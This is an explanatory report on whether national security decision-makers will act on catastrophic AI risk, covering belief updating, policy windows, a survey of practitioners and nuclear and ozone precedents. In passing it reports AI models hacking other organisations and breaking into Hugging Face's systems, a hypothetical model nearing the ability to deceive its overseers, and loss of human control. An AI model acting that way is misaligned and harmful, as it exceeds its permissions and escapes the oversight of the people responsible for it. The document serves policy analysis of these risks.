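# Will Governments Take Catastrophic AI Risk Seriously? Beliefs, Perceived Risk and Wake-Up Events

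## From warning to belief to action: the question and its terms

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that advanced artificial intelligence causes mass death or a lasting loss of human control, through misuse, accident or the AI's own actions. Computer scientists and the heads of several companies that build the technology have warned of it for years. Government responses depend on a fairly small group of national security decision-makers: heads of government, ministers, senior security and intelligence officials, and the legislators who oversee them. Observers disagree sharply about whether these decision-makers will take the danger seriously in time, and about what would lead them to do so.

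Some expect AI progress alone to make governments take the risk seriously. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, forecast in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the American security state would wake up as AI systems grew more powerful. The head of one AI company expects it to take a disaster, according to Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. In February 2026 Russell told an Indian broadcaster that this executive had privately described a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, the Soviet reactor accident of 1986, as the best case, because it "would get governments to regulate" (quoted in NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*). Russell gave a fuller version in a podcast that summer, quoted in Nathan Gardels's *AI Has Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition*. In that version, the executive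 expects no government intervention before such a disaster. He calls it the best case because in the other future he can imagine, governments stay out and a much bigger, perhaps irreversible catastrophe comes later.

The remark is a hunch from a well-placed person. Russell has not named the executive, so nobody can ask him what he has seen in his dealings with governments that makes him so sure. Russell's two tellings agree, which is evidence that he remembers the remark correctly but little evidence that the executive is right. Other people share the hunch. *Warning shots*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, opens by saying that many people assume governments will do nothing until an AI goes rogue and people die. Its author disagrees, having watched concern spread for more than fifteen years, and very fast since the start of 2026. The author also thinks job losses might turn the public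 against AI without a disaster.

*Will there be warning shots?*, an online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, takes a bleaker view than the executive's. It argues that even a large and fairly unambiguous warning might bring a minimal or unserious response, or one that backfires. Its comparison is COVID-19, a disaster that most people think governments handled badly, though they disagree about which parts.

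These forecasts conflate believing in the risk with acting on it. An official who has seen the evidence may remain unconvinced, and one who is convinced may still do nothing because action looks expensive or futile. A disaster may convince officials of the risk without making action look any less expensive or futile.

### What the terms cover

*Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), a primer for national security practitioners from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), defines dangers by who has to deal with them, as officials tend to do. Local authorities respond to an emergency and regional ones to a disaster. A catastrophe demands a response from the highest levels of the state, but at first even they cannot manage it, or they mismanage it, with large losses of life or economic vitality. An existential event would overwhelm every state and end in human extinction or the irreversible collapse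 of civilisation. CNAS advised practitioners to concentrate on catastrophes, which it considered nearer and less speculative than existential events. Many are also variants of threats the US government already worries about, such as biological attack, nuclear escalation and financial meltdown.

The definition of catastrophic AI risk given above is wider than CNAS's because it includes a lasting loss of human control, which could easily fall into CNAS's existential class. The distinction still matters for persuasion. An official who has spent twenty years on biological weapons needs little new theory to worry about an AI system that helps someone make one, but would need a different sort of belief to worry about an AI system that escapes its makers.

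That second danger, loss of control, is a situation in which AI systems act against their operators' wishes and nobody can readily stop them. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* defines it similarly, as a failure of human oversight to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic results. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for scheming and deception, found the phrase in California's Senate Bill 53, in a federal bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, and in the code of practice that accompanies the European Union's AI Act. Yet according to Apollo, policymakers share no working understanding of the term, and RAND found no consensus on which capabilities could lead to it. So after an incident, one official can call it a loss of control and another a software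 fault, with no agreed test to settle the matter.

A warning shot is an event short of catastrophe that makes a larger future danger credible. It may do harm, be a near miss, or simply demonstrate that something is possible. The Soviet satellite Sputnik, launched in 1957, hurt nobody, but Americans reasoned that a country able to put a satellite into orbit might put up a larger one with nuclear warheads, according to another essay called *Warning shots*, on the Effective Altruism Forum. IST's *Q&A* (2026), an interview with three researchers at the Institute for Security and Technology, describes a framework for systematically tracking AI warning shots and alerting policymakers to them before the point of no return.

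### How an event changes a belief

Perceived risk is how likely and how bad a decision-maker thinks a harm is, whatever its true size. The standard account of how evidence ought to change the "how likely" part is Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability. In its simplest form it works with odds:

odds after the event = odds before the event × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing the event if the danger is real, divided by the chance of seeing it if the danger is not real. Here, "the danger is real" means that a catastrophe will follow unless someone acts. Suppose an AI system does something alarming, and everyone agrees that this was ten times as likely if the danger is real as it would be if the danger is not real.

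An official who began at 2% held odds of 2 to 98. Multiplying by ten gives 20 to 98, which is a probability of 20/118, or about 17%. A colleague who began at 0.1% held odds of 1 to 999, and the same event raises them to 10 to 999, or about 1%. Both have reasoned correctly from the same facts, but the first now thinks there is a one-in-six chance of catastrophe and will probably want to discuss it, while the second has gone from thinking the idea absurd to thinking it very unlikely.

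This is one reason to ask what decision-makers believed before an event as well as what they did after it. A briefing that seems to fail may have raised the listener's estimate by a factor of ten. A second event of equal strength would raise the sceptical official's estimate from 1% to about 9% and her colleague's to 67%, provided it was independent evidence and not the same fault recurring.

Quiet periods are evidence too. Suppose the alarming event had a 50% chance of happening within a year if the danger was real and a 5% chance if it was not, which is the same ratio of ten. If the year passes without it, the official who began at 2% should drop to about 1.1%. People who predict a disaster by a certain date lose credibility in this way when the date passes without one.

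In practice officials rarely agree on the ratio. If a minister suspects that the company staged the incident for publicity, or that a human hacker did it, she will think it nearly as likely in a safe world as in a dangerous one. At a ratio of two, an official who thought there was a 2% chance of living in the dangerous world would raise that to about 4%. How far an attack or accident changes officials' beliefs therefore depends heavily on attribution, the work of establishing who or what caused it, and they can learn little about AI from even a spectacular event.

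### Why a believer may still do nothing

Suppose that the evidence has done its work. Action has a price, and the price usually comes due before the benefit. A simple rule for the choice is to act when

p × r × L > C

where p is the perceived probability of the catastrophe, r is the share of the risk that one's own action would remove, L is the loss if the catastrophe happens, and C is the near-term cost of acting. The left side is the harm that the official expects to prevent.

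Let L be 1,000 and C be 5, in any unit, so that the catastrophe is 200 times as bad as the cost of the measure. Let r be 0.1, meaning that the government, acting alone, can remove a tenth of the risk. At p = 1% the left side is 0.01 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 1, which is less than 5, and the official does nothing. At p = 10% the left side is 10, and she acts, so in this case a change in belief changes her behaviour.

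Then suppose that rival countries will carry on regardless, so that one government's restraint removes only a fiftieth of the risk. With r at 0.02 and p still at 10%, the left side is 2, so the official now has no reason to act, even though her beliefs have not changed.

The numbers are illustrative. Nobody has measured r for an AI policy, and no minister does this calculation. But under the rule, action starts to make sense when belief reaches C / (r × L). That threshold is 5% when r is 0.1 and 25% when r is 0.02. The official whom the alarming event moved to 17% is above the first threshold but below the second. Her sceptical colleague, at 1%, is below both. If r is 0.02, neither official would act, and an outside observer might well conclude that neither believed in the danger.

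Russell describes the companies' position in the same terms. According to Gardels, he sees their chief executives in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does best by carrying on whatever the others do, although all would be better off if all stopped. Russell argues that a chief executive who held back a new system until it was safe would lose his investors and his job without doing any good. He reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind both said in 2026 that they want to stop, but only if everyone else does. Their p is evidently high, but they carry on because of r and a C that includes the company.

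An agreement among rivals changes this calculation more than any warning could. If joint restraint removed half the risk, r would be 0.5, the threshold would fall to 1%, and even the sceptical official would be close to acting. Governments might therefore reach a serious agreement with quite weak beliefs about the risk if each could trust the others to keep it. Without that trust, they might fail to reach one even if their beliefs were strong.

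Timing also affects r. Russell distinguishes the moment when humans lose control from an earlier one, much harder to notice, when the time left before that loss becomes shorter than the time needed to learn how to prevent it. Most of the people he talks to think the earlier moment has already passed. If they are right, each year of waiting for a clearer warning both raises p and lowers r.

The rule is a simplification. A politician's own L may be much smaller than the country's, since a catastrophe in fifteen years will fall on a successor, while C falls on her. Restraint could also add to the risk if it let a more reckless rival take the lead. And C varies enormously between measures. An official who puts the risk at 1% would still fund a small testing office with a C of 0.1 if it removed a fiftieth of the risk, because the expected benefit is 0.01 × 0.02 × 1,000, or 0.2. Because an official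 needs very little belief in the risk to support measures with a low C, their adoption is weak evidence of what a government thinks.

### Policy windows and focusing events

Governments also don't make decisions the way a single person calculating the best option would. Officials face many more problems than they can attend to. The best-known account of how a problem gets their attention is *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), which the American political scientist John Kingdon based on interviews with people working on health and transport policy. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe his framework as an explanation of policymaking under ambiguity, where people can think about the same problem in more than one way.

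Kingdon described policymaking as three largely independent streams. The problem stream holds the conditions that compete for officials' attention. The policy stream holds solutions, which specialists and advocates develop and keep ready, often for years. The politics stream consists of who is in power, what interest groups want and what politicians take the national mood to be. Large change becomes possible when someone joins all three during a policy window, a short period in which people recognise a problem, a workable solution exists and the politics are favourable. Kingdon called these people policy entrepreneurs. They often have a solution first and then look for a problem to attach it to.

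Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) point out that advocates may have to produce solutions before policymakers notice the problem, since attention often shifts elsewhere before anyone can work through the options from scratch. They write that many opportunities for policy change open, but most close before anyone uses them. This is the weak point in the hope that a Chernobyl-like AI disaster would lead governments to act. A disaster would draw attention to the problem and create some of the political will to address it, but advocates would still need to have a bill ready.

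In the decision rule, the problem stream mostly affects p. A well-designed solution raises r and may lower C, and a change in the national mood lowers C for the politicians who have to vote. This mapping is rough, but it explains how the same warning can lead to a law in one year but only a speech in another.

Kingdon wrote that problems "need a little push". The push can come from a worsening statistic or from what he called a focusing event: a crisis or disaster, a powerful symbol that catches on, or a policymaker's personal experience. Thomas Birkland, who did more than anyone to make the idea testable, thought this definition too loose. In *After Disaster* he studied earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and narrowed the term to fit them. DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021) give his full definition in *During Disaster*. A focusing event is sudden and relatively rare.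 It does harm or reveals the possibility of greater future harm, and the harm falls, or could fall, on a particular place or community. Policymakers and the public learn of the event at virtually the same time.

The last condition separates a focusing event from a warning shot. A near miss that only a few officials learn about through a classified report can profoundly change their beliefs without creating public pressure.

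Birkland called focusing events "potential" because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention one will draw. The grounding of the tanker *Exxon Valdez* in Alaska in 1989 broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. School shootings in the United States fill the news and the agenda but often lead to little legislation. Birkland (2019) recounts in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* that people blamed the shootings on guns, video games, lax parents and much else, and that when Congress did act, its laws dealt with criminal penalties and money for school security. Congress could readily legislate on those matters.

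That 2019 paper partly retracts Birkland's earlier assumption that a disaster brings its causes into focus and so narrows the argument about what to do. He came to think that the parties can interpret a large event almost however they like, and that it guarantees no change in policy or anything else. After the *Exxon Valdez* spill, with its photographs of oiled birds, oil companies sent fewer representatives to Congress and spoke of spills in general. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power plant, which did no visible damage, the nuclear industry's representatives were more willing to appear, and they presented the accident as a success because the backup systems had worked. An AI company that catches its own model misbehaving could likewise argue that its safeguards worked, and it may be right. In Bayesian terms, such disputes are about the likelihood ratio, which measures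 how strongly the event supports one hypothesis over another.

Policymakers are more likely to respond to repeated events than to a single one. Kingdon found that all his interviewees who mentioned air crashes did so in 1979, after two dramatic accidents within a year. A second event soon after the first can make what looked like a fluke look like a trend. DeLeo and colleagues cite research suggesting that single events tend not to open policy windows, and that experience has to accumulate first. The sceptical official in the example above, who needed a second shock to get from 1% to 9%, would be a fairly typical legislator.

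AI may or may not produce events of this kind. DeLeo and colleagues argue that COVID-19, despite its size, was not a focusing event in the classic sense, because experts had expected a pandemic, it built up over weeks and months, and it happened everywhere. Much of the evidence about AI also builds up gradually, one test result at a time. But DeLeo and colleagues add that the line between an event and an accumulating statistic is blurred. When figures worsen fast enough, as in the Ebola epidemic of 2014, they can put a problem on the agenda much as a disaster does.

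### Six levels of response

To compare governments, it helps to rank what they do by how far it binds them.

| Level | Response | What the government does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Dismissal | Ignores the danger or denies it |
| 1 | Statements | Acknowledges the danger in speeches or declarations |
| 2 | Information-gathering and new offices | Orders inquiries, pays for testing, sets up a body to study the problem |
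| 3 | Voluntary commitments | Obtains or makes promises that carry no legal penalty |
| 4 | Binding rules | Passes laws or regulations that it can enforce |
| 5 | Costly restraint | Slows, halts or gives up something it wants, at a real price in money or advantage |

The Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, in which 28 countries affirmed that AI could do "catastrophic" harm, sits at level 1. The Oil Pollution Act would sit at level 4. The steps between levels are not equal in size. A government gives up very little by setting up an office, but it could lose its lead over a rival by stopping the development of a frontier model, one of the most capable at the time. Governments also fall back to lower levels, and parts of the same government can be at different levels, as when a legislature is writing binding rules while the president calls the danger a fantasy.

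Measures count towards a level only if they are meant to reduce the danger, however large they are. Within a year of Sputnik's launch, for example, Congress had passed the National Defense Education Act, which put billions into education, and by 1959 the National Science Foundation's annual budget had tripled. Few warning shots have changed a government's behaviour so quickly, but the United States responded by speeding up. A president who becomes convinced that AI is immensely powerful may also decide to speed up and spend accordingly, which would still count as level 0.

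## What national security practitioners believe, and how the danger reaches them

How strongly an alarming event affects an official depends on what she believed beforehand, but researchers have seldom asked about those beliefs. When the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, announced a survey of national security professionals in *IST launches the AI Risk Barometer project* (2025), it called the existing evidence on them limited. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reported the results eleven months later.

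### The survey of 111 practitioners

IST sent 350 invitations through its professional networks and to people respondents suggested. Between 30 April and 15 July 2026, 111 people completed the survey, sixteen of them in an interview. The survey had more than 70 questions and took most of an hour, and respondents received $150. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies predictions, helped prepare the survey, and two of the four authors work there.

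Most respondents (87%) work or have worked for the US government, for a median of ten years. They include retired generals, former under secretaries and former senior directors of the National Security Council. Among those with government experience, 47% had served in the Defense Department and 33% in the Executive Office of the President. Only 17%, about sixteen people, had worked in or for Congress, so the survey is a much better guide to the views of senior officials and advisers than to those of legislators.

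Respondents were most worried about dangers close to the ones they already handle. When IST asked for the top three threats from AI to national security, 72% included adversarial misuse, such as AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons, and 51% included automated disinformation. Humans gradually ceding agency to AI systems and security holes in the AI systems themselves were each included by 39%. IST also asked for dates and probabilities, using "AGI-like" (from artificial general intelligence) to mean a future system with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains.

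| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| When will AGI-like systems emerge? | Median 2032; 80% expected them by 2035 |
| How likely is AI to operate outside human control within ten years? | Median 33%; the middle half of answers ran from 15% to 75% |
| How likely is AI to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050? | 40% of respondents said at least 5%; 26% said at least 10% |
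| How likely is AI to cause human extinction within 50 years? | A majority said below 1% |
| How much risk of catastrophe should society accept for the benefits of AI leadership? | 35% said below 1%; 26% said 5% or more; 24% were too uncertain to say |

The 33% is a median probability, so half the respondents put the chance of AI escaping human control at about one in three or lower. IST misreported this in its own publicity. It wrote in its press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), that 33% of respondents expected the scenario to occur. At the launch event, the lead author called respondents "very confident" that it would (Mauro, *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

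The press release also describes AI beyond human control "with no way to regain it", a phrase missing from the report's account of the question. An AI agent that operated outside human control on a rented server for a week would fit the report's wording but not the press release's. If respondents had such an event in mind, that would explain why most of them put the chance of a catastrophe with ten million deaths below 10%. Or they may think humans could lose control permanently without dying in large numbers.

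IST's headline finding was that 61% put the risk of catastrophe at or above the most they thought society should accept. That is 34 of the 56 people who gave a concrete answer to both questions, out of 111 respondents. Of the 34, 25 (45% of the 56) put the risk in a higher band than their limit, so they clearly think it is too high. The other nine (16%) put it in the same band as their limit, where it might still be under the limit.

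Even so, few wanted drastic measures. When asked to weigh the speed of AI development against safety, 38% chose a balance, 32% favoured safety and 29% favoured speed. Only 12% strongly prioritised safety. Respondents rated model testing the most effective of the ways to reduce catastrophic risk that IST listed, and international coordination the least effective. In terms of the decision rule, many of them have a high p but little faith in the measure that could raise r the most. People answering a questionnaire also don't have to give anything up, unlike officials making choices in a simulated crisis.

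Officials can also agree about what AI can do without being equally worried by it. According to the press release, 87% of respondents agreed that AI can infer sensitive information from open sources, but only 6% ranked this ability among the top three threats. IST suggests that officials who lack technical expertise don't recognize the risk a capability creates. That may be so, but respondents could pick only three threats, and someone could take inference seriously and still rank it fourth. The ability is also useful to American analysts, and 73% of respondents named intelligence analysis and early warning as an area where AI could bring the most benefit.

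The Future of Life Institute, which funded the survey, had a stake in the subject. In October 2025 it published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligent AI until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. IST says its authors alone are responsible for the analysis.

The choice of respondents is a bigger problem. About 93% had already engaged with AI policy, risk or strategy, and IST acknowledges that its sample probably overrepresents people who think AI is important. About 29 respondents, or 26%, put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more. If all 239 people who were invited but did not finish would have put it below 10%, the share among everyone invited would be 8%. All the respondents were based in the United States. IST also showed everyone the answer options in the same order, which may have favoured the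 options near the top.

According to Mauro's account of the launch, the survey opened just after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and closed just before the news that an OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face's systems. The responses could therefore reflect the shock of the Mythos announcement, but not that of the breach.

### Legislators and their staff

Some surveys have reached people in and around Congress but did not ask them about catastrophic AI risk. *AI use surges among policymakers* (Hawkins, 2026) reported on a Penta Group survey of 2,060 US federal policymakers and senior staff, in which 27% said that AI informs their perspective on a topic, up from 17% in 2025. That puts chatbots on a par with experts and web searches. *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (Institute for Family Studies, 2026) reported that 57% of congressional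 aides polled by the firm CNCT Capitol Pulse wanted a mix of federal and state rules for AI. Aides could want this whether or not they think AI could cause a catastrophe.

*What Washington Says About AGI* used a scoring prompt to grade public statements by members of Congress, and found that roughly 20 of the 535 members take AGI seriously. Not all of them fear it. Senators Bernie Sanders and Richard Blumenthal are listed as worried about safety, but Rick Crawford, a Republican representative from Arkansas, does not discuss the risk of extinction.

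In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026), Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who runs the French AI safety think tank CeSIA, cites a tracker with a higher count, about 40 members who have publicly discussed AGI or loss of control. Segerie writes that the number was a handful in early 2023 and doubles roughly every five and a half months. That rate can only describe recent growth, because going from five members to 40 in about forty months is three doublings, or about one every thirteen months.

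Legislators raise more varied concerns when they talk among themselves. At a House subcommittee roundtable in April 2026, described in the Office of Rep. Min's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), one member worried that federal workers were giving sensitive data to chatbots, and another asked about pornographic images made from people's likenesses. A third feared an unusual form of losing control, in which an AI system might stop American forces from taking lethal action because it had reached its own moral conclusion.

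In Britain, the evidence comes from a campaign by ControlAI, a non-profit that warns of extinction from superintelligent AI. It began briefing parliamentarians in September 2024, according to its *What we learned from briefing 140 lawmakers on the threat*. By March 2026 it had briefed 279 lawmakers in several countries and more than 90 US congressional offices, by its own count (ControlAI, 2026), and over 110 British lawmakers had backed its statement that superintelligence is a national security threat. According to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, about three employees worked directly on the British campaign, and they started with no parliamentary contacts. Two debates in the House of Lords followed.

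This shows that some legislators will endorse the warning once somebody explains it to them. It is weak evidence about the typical member, because those who accept a meeting are probably more open to the idea, and signing a statement requires little of them. The Labour MP Alex Sobel went further and introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to prevent the development of superintelligence. But private members' bills very rarely become law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*.

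None of this evidence comes from a survey that asked a sample of legislators how likely catastrophe is. IST's main figures also don't show what military officers think, because they pool officers with diplomats, congressional staff and academics. Outside government, the Council on Foreign Relations surveyed 350 foreign policy experts. In *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future*, Brandt and Segal report that the experts agreed on almost nothing except that nobody is prepared to govern the AI capabilities that could be coming.

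### How a warning travels

A warning about a frontier model typically starts as a test result, at the company that built the model or at an outside evaluator. A government AI institute may examine it and pass it to staff in a department or agency. Those staff decide whether to include it in a briefing for the principal, meaning the president, minister or committee chair who can act. The warning can stall or change at each step.

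News of a dangerous AI model may never get from the company to the government. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a fictional case in which a model speeds up AI research tenfold and comes close to being able to deceive the scientists who oversee it. Some employees see the danger, but they don't know whom in government to contact, or when anyone there would take them seriously. The paper proposes regular government interviews with employees, resident inspectors like those at nuclear plants, and a hotline staffed by people trained to recognise an AI emergency.

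Without such arrangements, officials depend on what developers choose to publish. When House members asked for hearings in August 2026, their letter (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026) relied on OpenAI's and Anthropic's own announcements that their test models had hacked other organisations. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues note that the published reports on that summer's incidents varied in detail and rigour. They also ask what instructions the models had received, because an outsider who hasn't seen the instructions cannot tell alarming behaviour from a badly specified test.

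A government institute could check developers' claims if it had the people and the access. Many of IST's respondents thought their government could not independently test and verify AI systems, and they complained of a "lack of technical expertise among senior officials". Segerie reports that people in charge of AI in one government did not know what a jailbreak is (a way of getting round a model's safeguards). IST's respondents feared that officials who cannot judge for themselves will believe vendors, who may exaggerate what a product can do or steer policy towards their own profits. Companies that a government depends on can therefore exaggerate a warning or play it down.

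Agency staff then have to fit the warning into their procedures for ranking threats. The UK's National Security Risk Assessment excludes emerging risks more than two years away, and those with an assessed likelihood below 1 in 100,000 a year, according to Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*. They argue that these rules exclude the kind of novel and uncertain risk that advanced AI poses. They add that the British system treats AI as a chronic influence on other risks rather than a possible emergency in itself.

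The two-year horizon is probably a bigger obstacle than the floor. If an assessor put the chance of an AI catastrophe before 2050 at only 1%, spread evenly over 24 years, the annual chance would be about 1 in 2,400, some forty times the floor. At 5%, it would be about 1 in 470. The floor would therefore exclude AI only if assessors thought the risk was minute, or that nearly all of it lay in later years. But the median respondent in the IST survey expected AGI-like systems in 2032, so an assessment made in 2026 with a two-year horizon would leave out any dangers from those systems. Once those dangers came within the horizon, the government would have at most two years to prepare.

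Wasil and colleagues noted in 2024 that the US National Preparedness Report did not include AI risks. But listing a risk does not guarantee good preparation for it. Mengesha and colleagues point out that pandemic influenza topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, yet the plans did not anticipate a virus that spreads from people without symptoms.

Even a warning that gets through all this needs some of a principal's time, and the people best placed to give the briefing have not always wanted to. In the talk *DoD & AGI Preparedness* (2025), Beall, a former Pentagon official, recalls that many technologists used to think it dangerous to discuss AGI with Washington at all, in case they accelerated the risks they feared. Beall thinks this is why many people there were still unaware of AGI or discounted it. By August 2026 congressional staff could attend a three-day course, Stanford HAI's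 *Congressional Boot Camp on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Senior European Commission officials held 97 meetings on AI in 2023, 84 with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics, according to figures that Segerie takes from the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory.

Some organisations that warn governments about AI also soften their warnings. Segerie describes a joint submission to an international consultation by about ten civil society organisations, most of which had publicly called for red lines on AI. They wanted access to officials and worried that officials would dismiss the whole submission if it named a risk they doubted, so the final text named none. CeSIA declined to sign, but for similar reasons it had removed the page about risks from its own website, which Segerie now considers a mistake.

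Even if the message arrives intact, the principal may distrust whoever sent it. After the Mythos announcement, people in ministers' offices asked Segerie whether it was just hype. He had to concede that Anthropic is very good at marketing before they would listen to him about the underlying trend. Advocates have interests too, and Segerie tells readers to discount his argument because his own think tank does this kind of work. A principal who suspects the messenger's motives will treat the warning as weak evidence, which is reasonable up to a point. But this means that a frontier model's developers, who know the most about it, are among the least able to persuade anyone that it is dangerous.

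Even a principal who is convinced of the danger may have no clear next step. Respondents to the IST survey described no framework or threshold for deciding how to respond to a sign of lost control. Beall said that many of the people he spoke to in Congress, government and industry were giving up and calling the race unstoppable. They believed in the danger but thought r was close to zero.

### Has anyone told them?

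Segerie estimates that a majority of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic AI risk, and that this is the main reason they aren't worried. The group he wants to reach includes advisers, cabinet staff and leading journalists, because he believes a president's opinion is roughly the average of the advisers' opinions.

The estimate rests mainly on two years of his meetings in Europe and at international bodies. He has neither a list of the 1,000 nor a sample of them. The lowest rung on his ladder of belief is knowing that serious people think there is a big problem. He writes that the senior policymaker in his median meeting starts below that rung, and that at least a third of the policymakers he has met at international forums had not reached it. Andrea Miotti, the head of ControlAI, made a similar claim about legislators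 in the Epoch Times article *More Than 100 UK Lawmakers Back Call for Regulations on Advanced AI*, but he too runs an organisation that exists to brief them.

Segerie made one systematic count, using the 1,534 written submissions to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI governance. He searched for exact words and found "cyber" in 518 submissions, "superintelligence" in 15 and "takeover" in one. A reader objected that many submissions discuss the danger in other words, and used a language model to find 108, or 7%, that raise loss of control or something like it. Segerie agreed that his search for "takeover" had been too narrow, but on a second reading he found only about nine that mentioned extinction, human disempowerment or uncontrollable superintelligence. Both counts cover only what organisations tell the UN, so they don't show what ministers believe.

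The IST survey is compatible with his claim but cannot test it, because nearly all respondents had already had the conversation. Respondents who worry about AI described colleagues and superiors who underestimate how fast it is moving. One said, "We are fighting the war of 2023 still." Others thought their leaders had dwelt on the risk too much.

A rival explanation is that policymakers have heard the argument and rejected it. Segerie attributes this view to Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI. After the 2026 summit in Delhi, Ball reported that global policy circles consider talk of powerful AI impolite and see "AGI" as an American imperialist idea. Segerie replies that the messengers should therefore be independent of American companies. But if Ball is right, more conversations of the same kind would achieve little. Advisers with access to the same information can also disagree,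 as they did in the White House in 2026.

Other readers accepted that policymakers know too little but doubted that informing them would be enough. A professional policy advocate argued that American politicians respond to votes and money, so changing their beliefs will be very hard unless donors and the public want the same thing. Segerie answered that public opinion has so far had little effect. He wrote that American polls have shown majority support for AI regulation for some time, but the White House has mostly not acted on it. In France, a video about superintelligence that his group helped bring about drew five million views, but his concrete successes came from face-to-face meetings. Another reader thought legislating on hypotheticals was bad practice and expected effective rules only after something had gone wrong.

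The most practical objection was about which danger to raise first. A commenter active in American politics could not name anyone who had convinced a political operator that superintelligence could escape control, but had convinced someone that a terrorist cell with a capable AI could start a pandemic. That fits the IST survey, where misuse came far ahead of ceding agency to AI. In Segerie's experience, though, officials who start with a familiar danger tend to stop there. He found that after Mythos they took an interest in cyberattacks but did not move on to other dangers.

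Even a frank conversation may do less than Segerie hopes. He cites a study by Broockman and Kalla in which ten-minute doorstep conversations, among the most effective forms of persuasion known, shifted attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations. He concludes that policymakers need to hear the warning repeatedly and from independent sources, and complains that funders treat this repetition as waste.

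## Earlier dangers: nuclear accidents, the ozone hole and the 1983 war scare

Conversation changes officials' minds slowly, so people who want governments to act on AI often end up discussing whether a disaster would change them faster. Four episodes between 1979 and 1987 give some idea of how frightening events can affect governments: two reactor accidents, the discovery of the ozone hole, and the 1983 nuclear war scare, which historians still argue about.

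### Two reactor accidents

On 28 March 1979 a cooling system failed at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Other equipment then failed, operators made mistakes, and part of the reactor's core melted. Very little radiation escaped and nobody died, but about 140,000 people chose to leave the area. Officials had contradicted one another, and *The China Syndrome*, a film about a similar accident and its cover-up, had opened twelve days earlier.

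President Jimmy Carter set up a commission of inquiry, and its report led to reforms in operator training, emergency planning and the design of plants to allow for human error. The industry created its own inspectorate, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which assessed members' plants and let companies see how they compared. Regulators approved no new commercial reactor until 2012. It is unclear how much of this was due to the accident, because safety rules were already getting stricter and companies had cancelled many planned plants before it happened, according to AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), a list of events that raised concern about a technology. The accident seems to have pushed American policy further in the direction it was already going.

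Other governments mostly watched; France and the Netherlands sent observers. In 1982 the UN-linked International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began sending teams to review plant safety in countries that invited them. No treaty followed. The faults lay in American training and regulation, which the United States could correct on its own.

On 26 April 1986 a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded and burned, spreading fallout across much of Europe. About 30 people died within three months. The World Health Organization estimated some 9,000 extra deaths from cancer, though others dispute the figure. The Soviet government tried to conceal the accident, but two days later workers at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden detected the radiation. The government admitted under Swedish pressure that something had happened, but gave a full account only in August.

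Within five months of the Chernobyl explosion, governments had adopted two binding conventions through the IAEA. They could move that fast because the agency already employed reactor experts and treaty drafters, and because the Soviet Union was a member. Without the agency, Western governments and the Soviet Union would first have had to agree on who should call the meeting. By comparison, governments spent nine years negotiating the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, although that treaty was much larger.

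The conventions' requirements matter because the executive in Russell's story chose Chernobyl as his example. States must tell each other about an accident whose radiation could cross a border, and they agree on how to help one another afterwards. Neither convention obliges anyone to run a reactor more safely or to close one. The conventions are binding rules, at level 4 on the response scale, but they are weak evidence of a change in belief because C was tiny.

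Individual countries made the costlier decisions. A referendum in Italy led to the closure of all its nuclear plants, and the Soviet Union slowed its construction of new ones. The contrast between national and international responses was sharper after the 2011 accident at Fukushima, Japan, which received the same top severity rating as Chernobyl. Internationally, governments agreed only to a non-binding action plan. But Japan shut down all its reactors, though it later restarted some, and Germany decided to close its reactors permanently.

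A government can therefore reach level 5 without a treaty, at least when it controls most of the danger. Closing Germany's reactors removed most of the risk of a reactor accident in Germany, so r was high whatever other countries did. But a government that halted its own frontier AI models would still face the danger from everyone else's. This difference seriously weakens the comparison between AI and nuclear power, and it would remain even after a bigger disaster.

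Three Mile Island also had a delayed effect abroad. It produced no international agreement, but it led the American nuclear industry to set up its own inspectorate. After Chernobyl, seven years later, the world's nuclear operators founded an association that copied this inspectorate, with similar peer reviews and shared performance data.

### The ozone hole

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the ozone layer. Ozone in the upper atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. The chemical industry resisted regulation for the next ten years, with considerable success. In 1985 scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica.

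Two years later, governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which required them to cut CFCs and allowed them to tighten the limits over time. Every country has since ratified it. The world has phased out 98% of ozone-depleting substances compared with 1990 levels.

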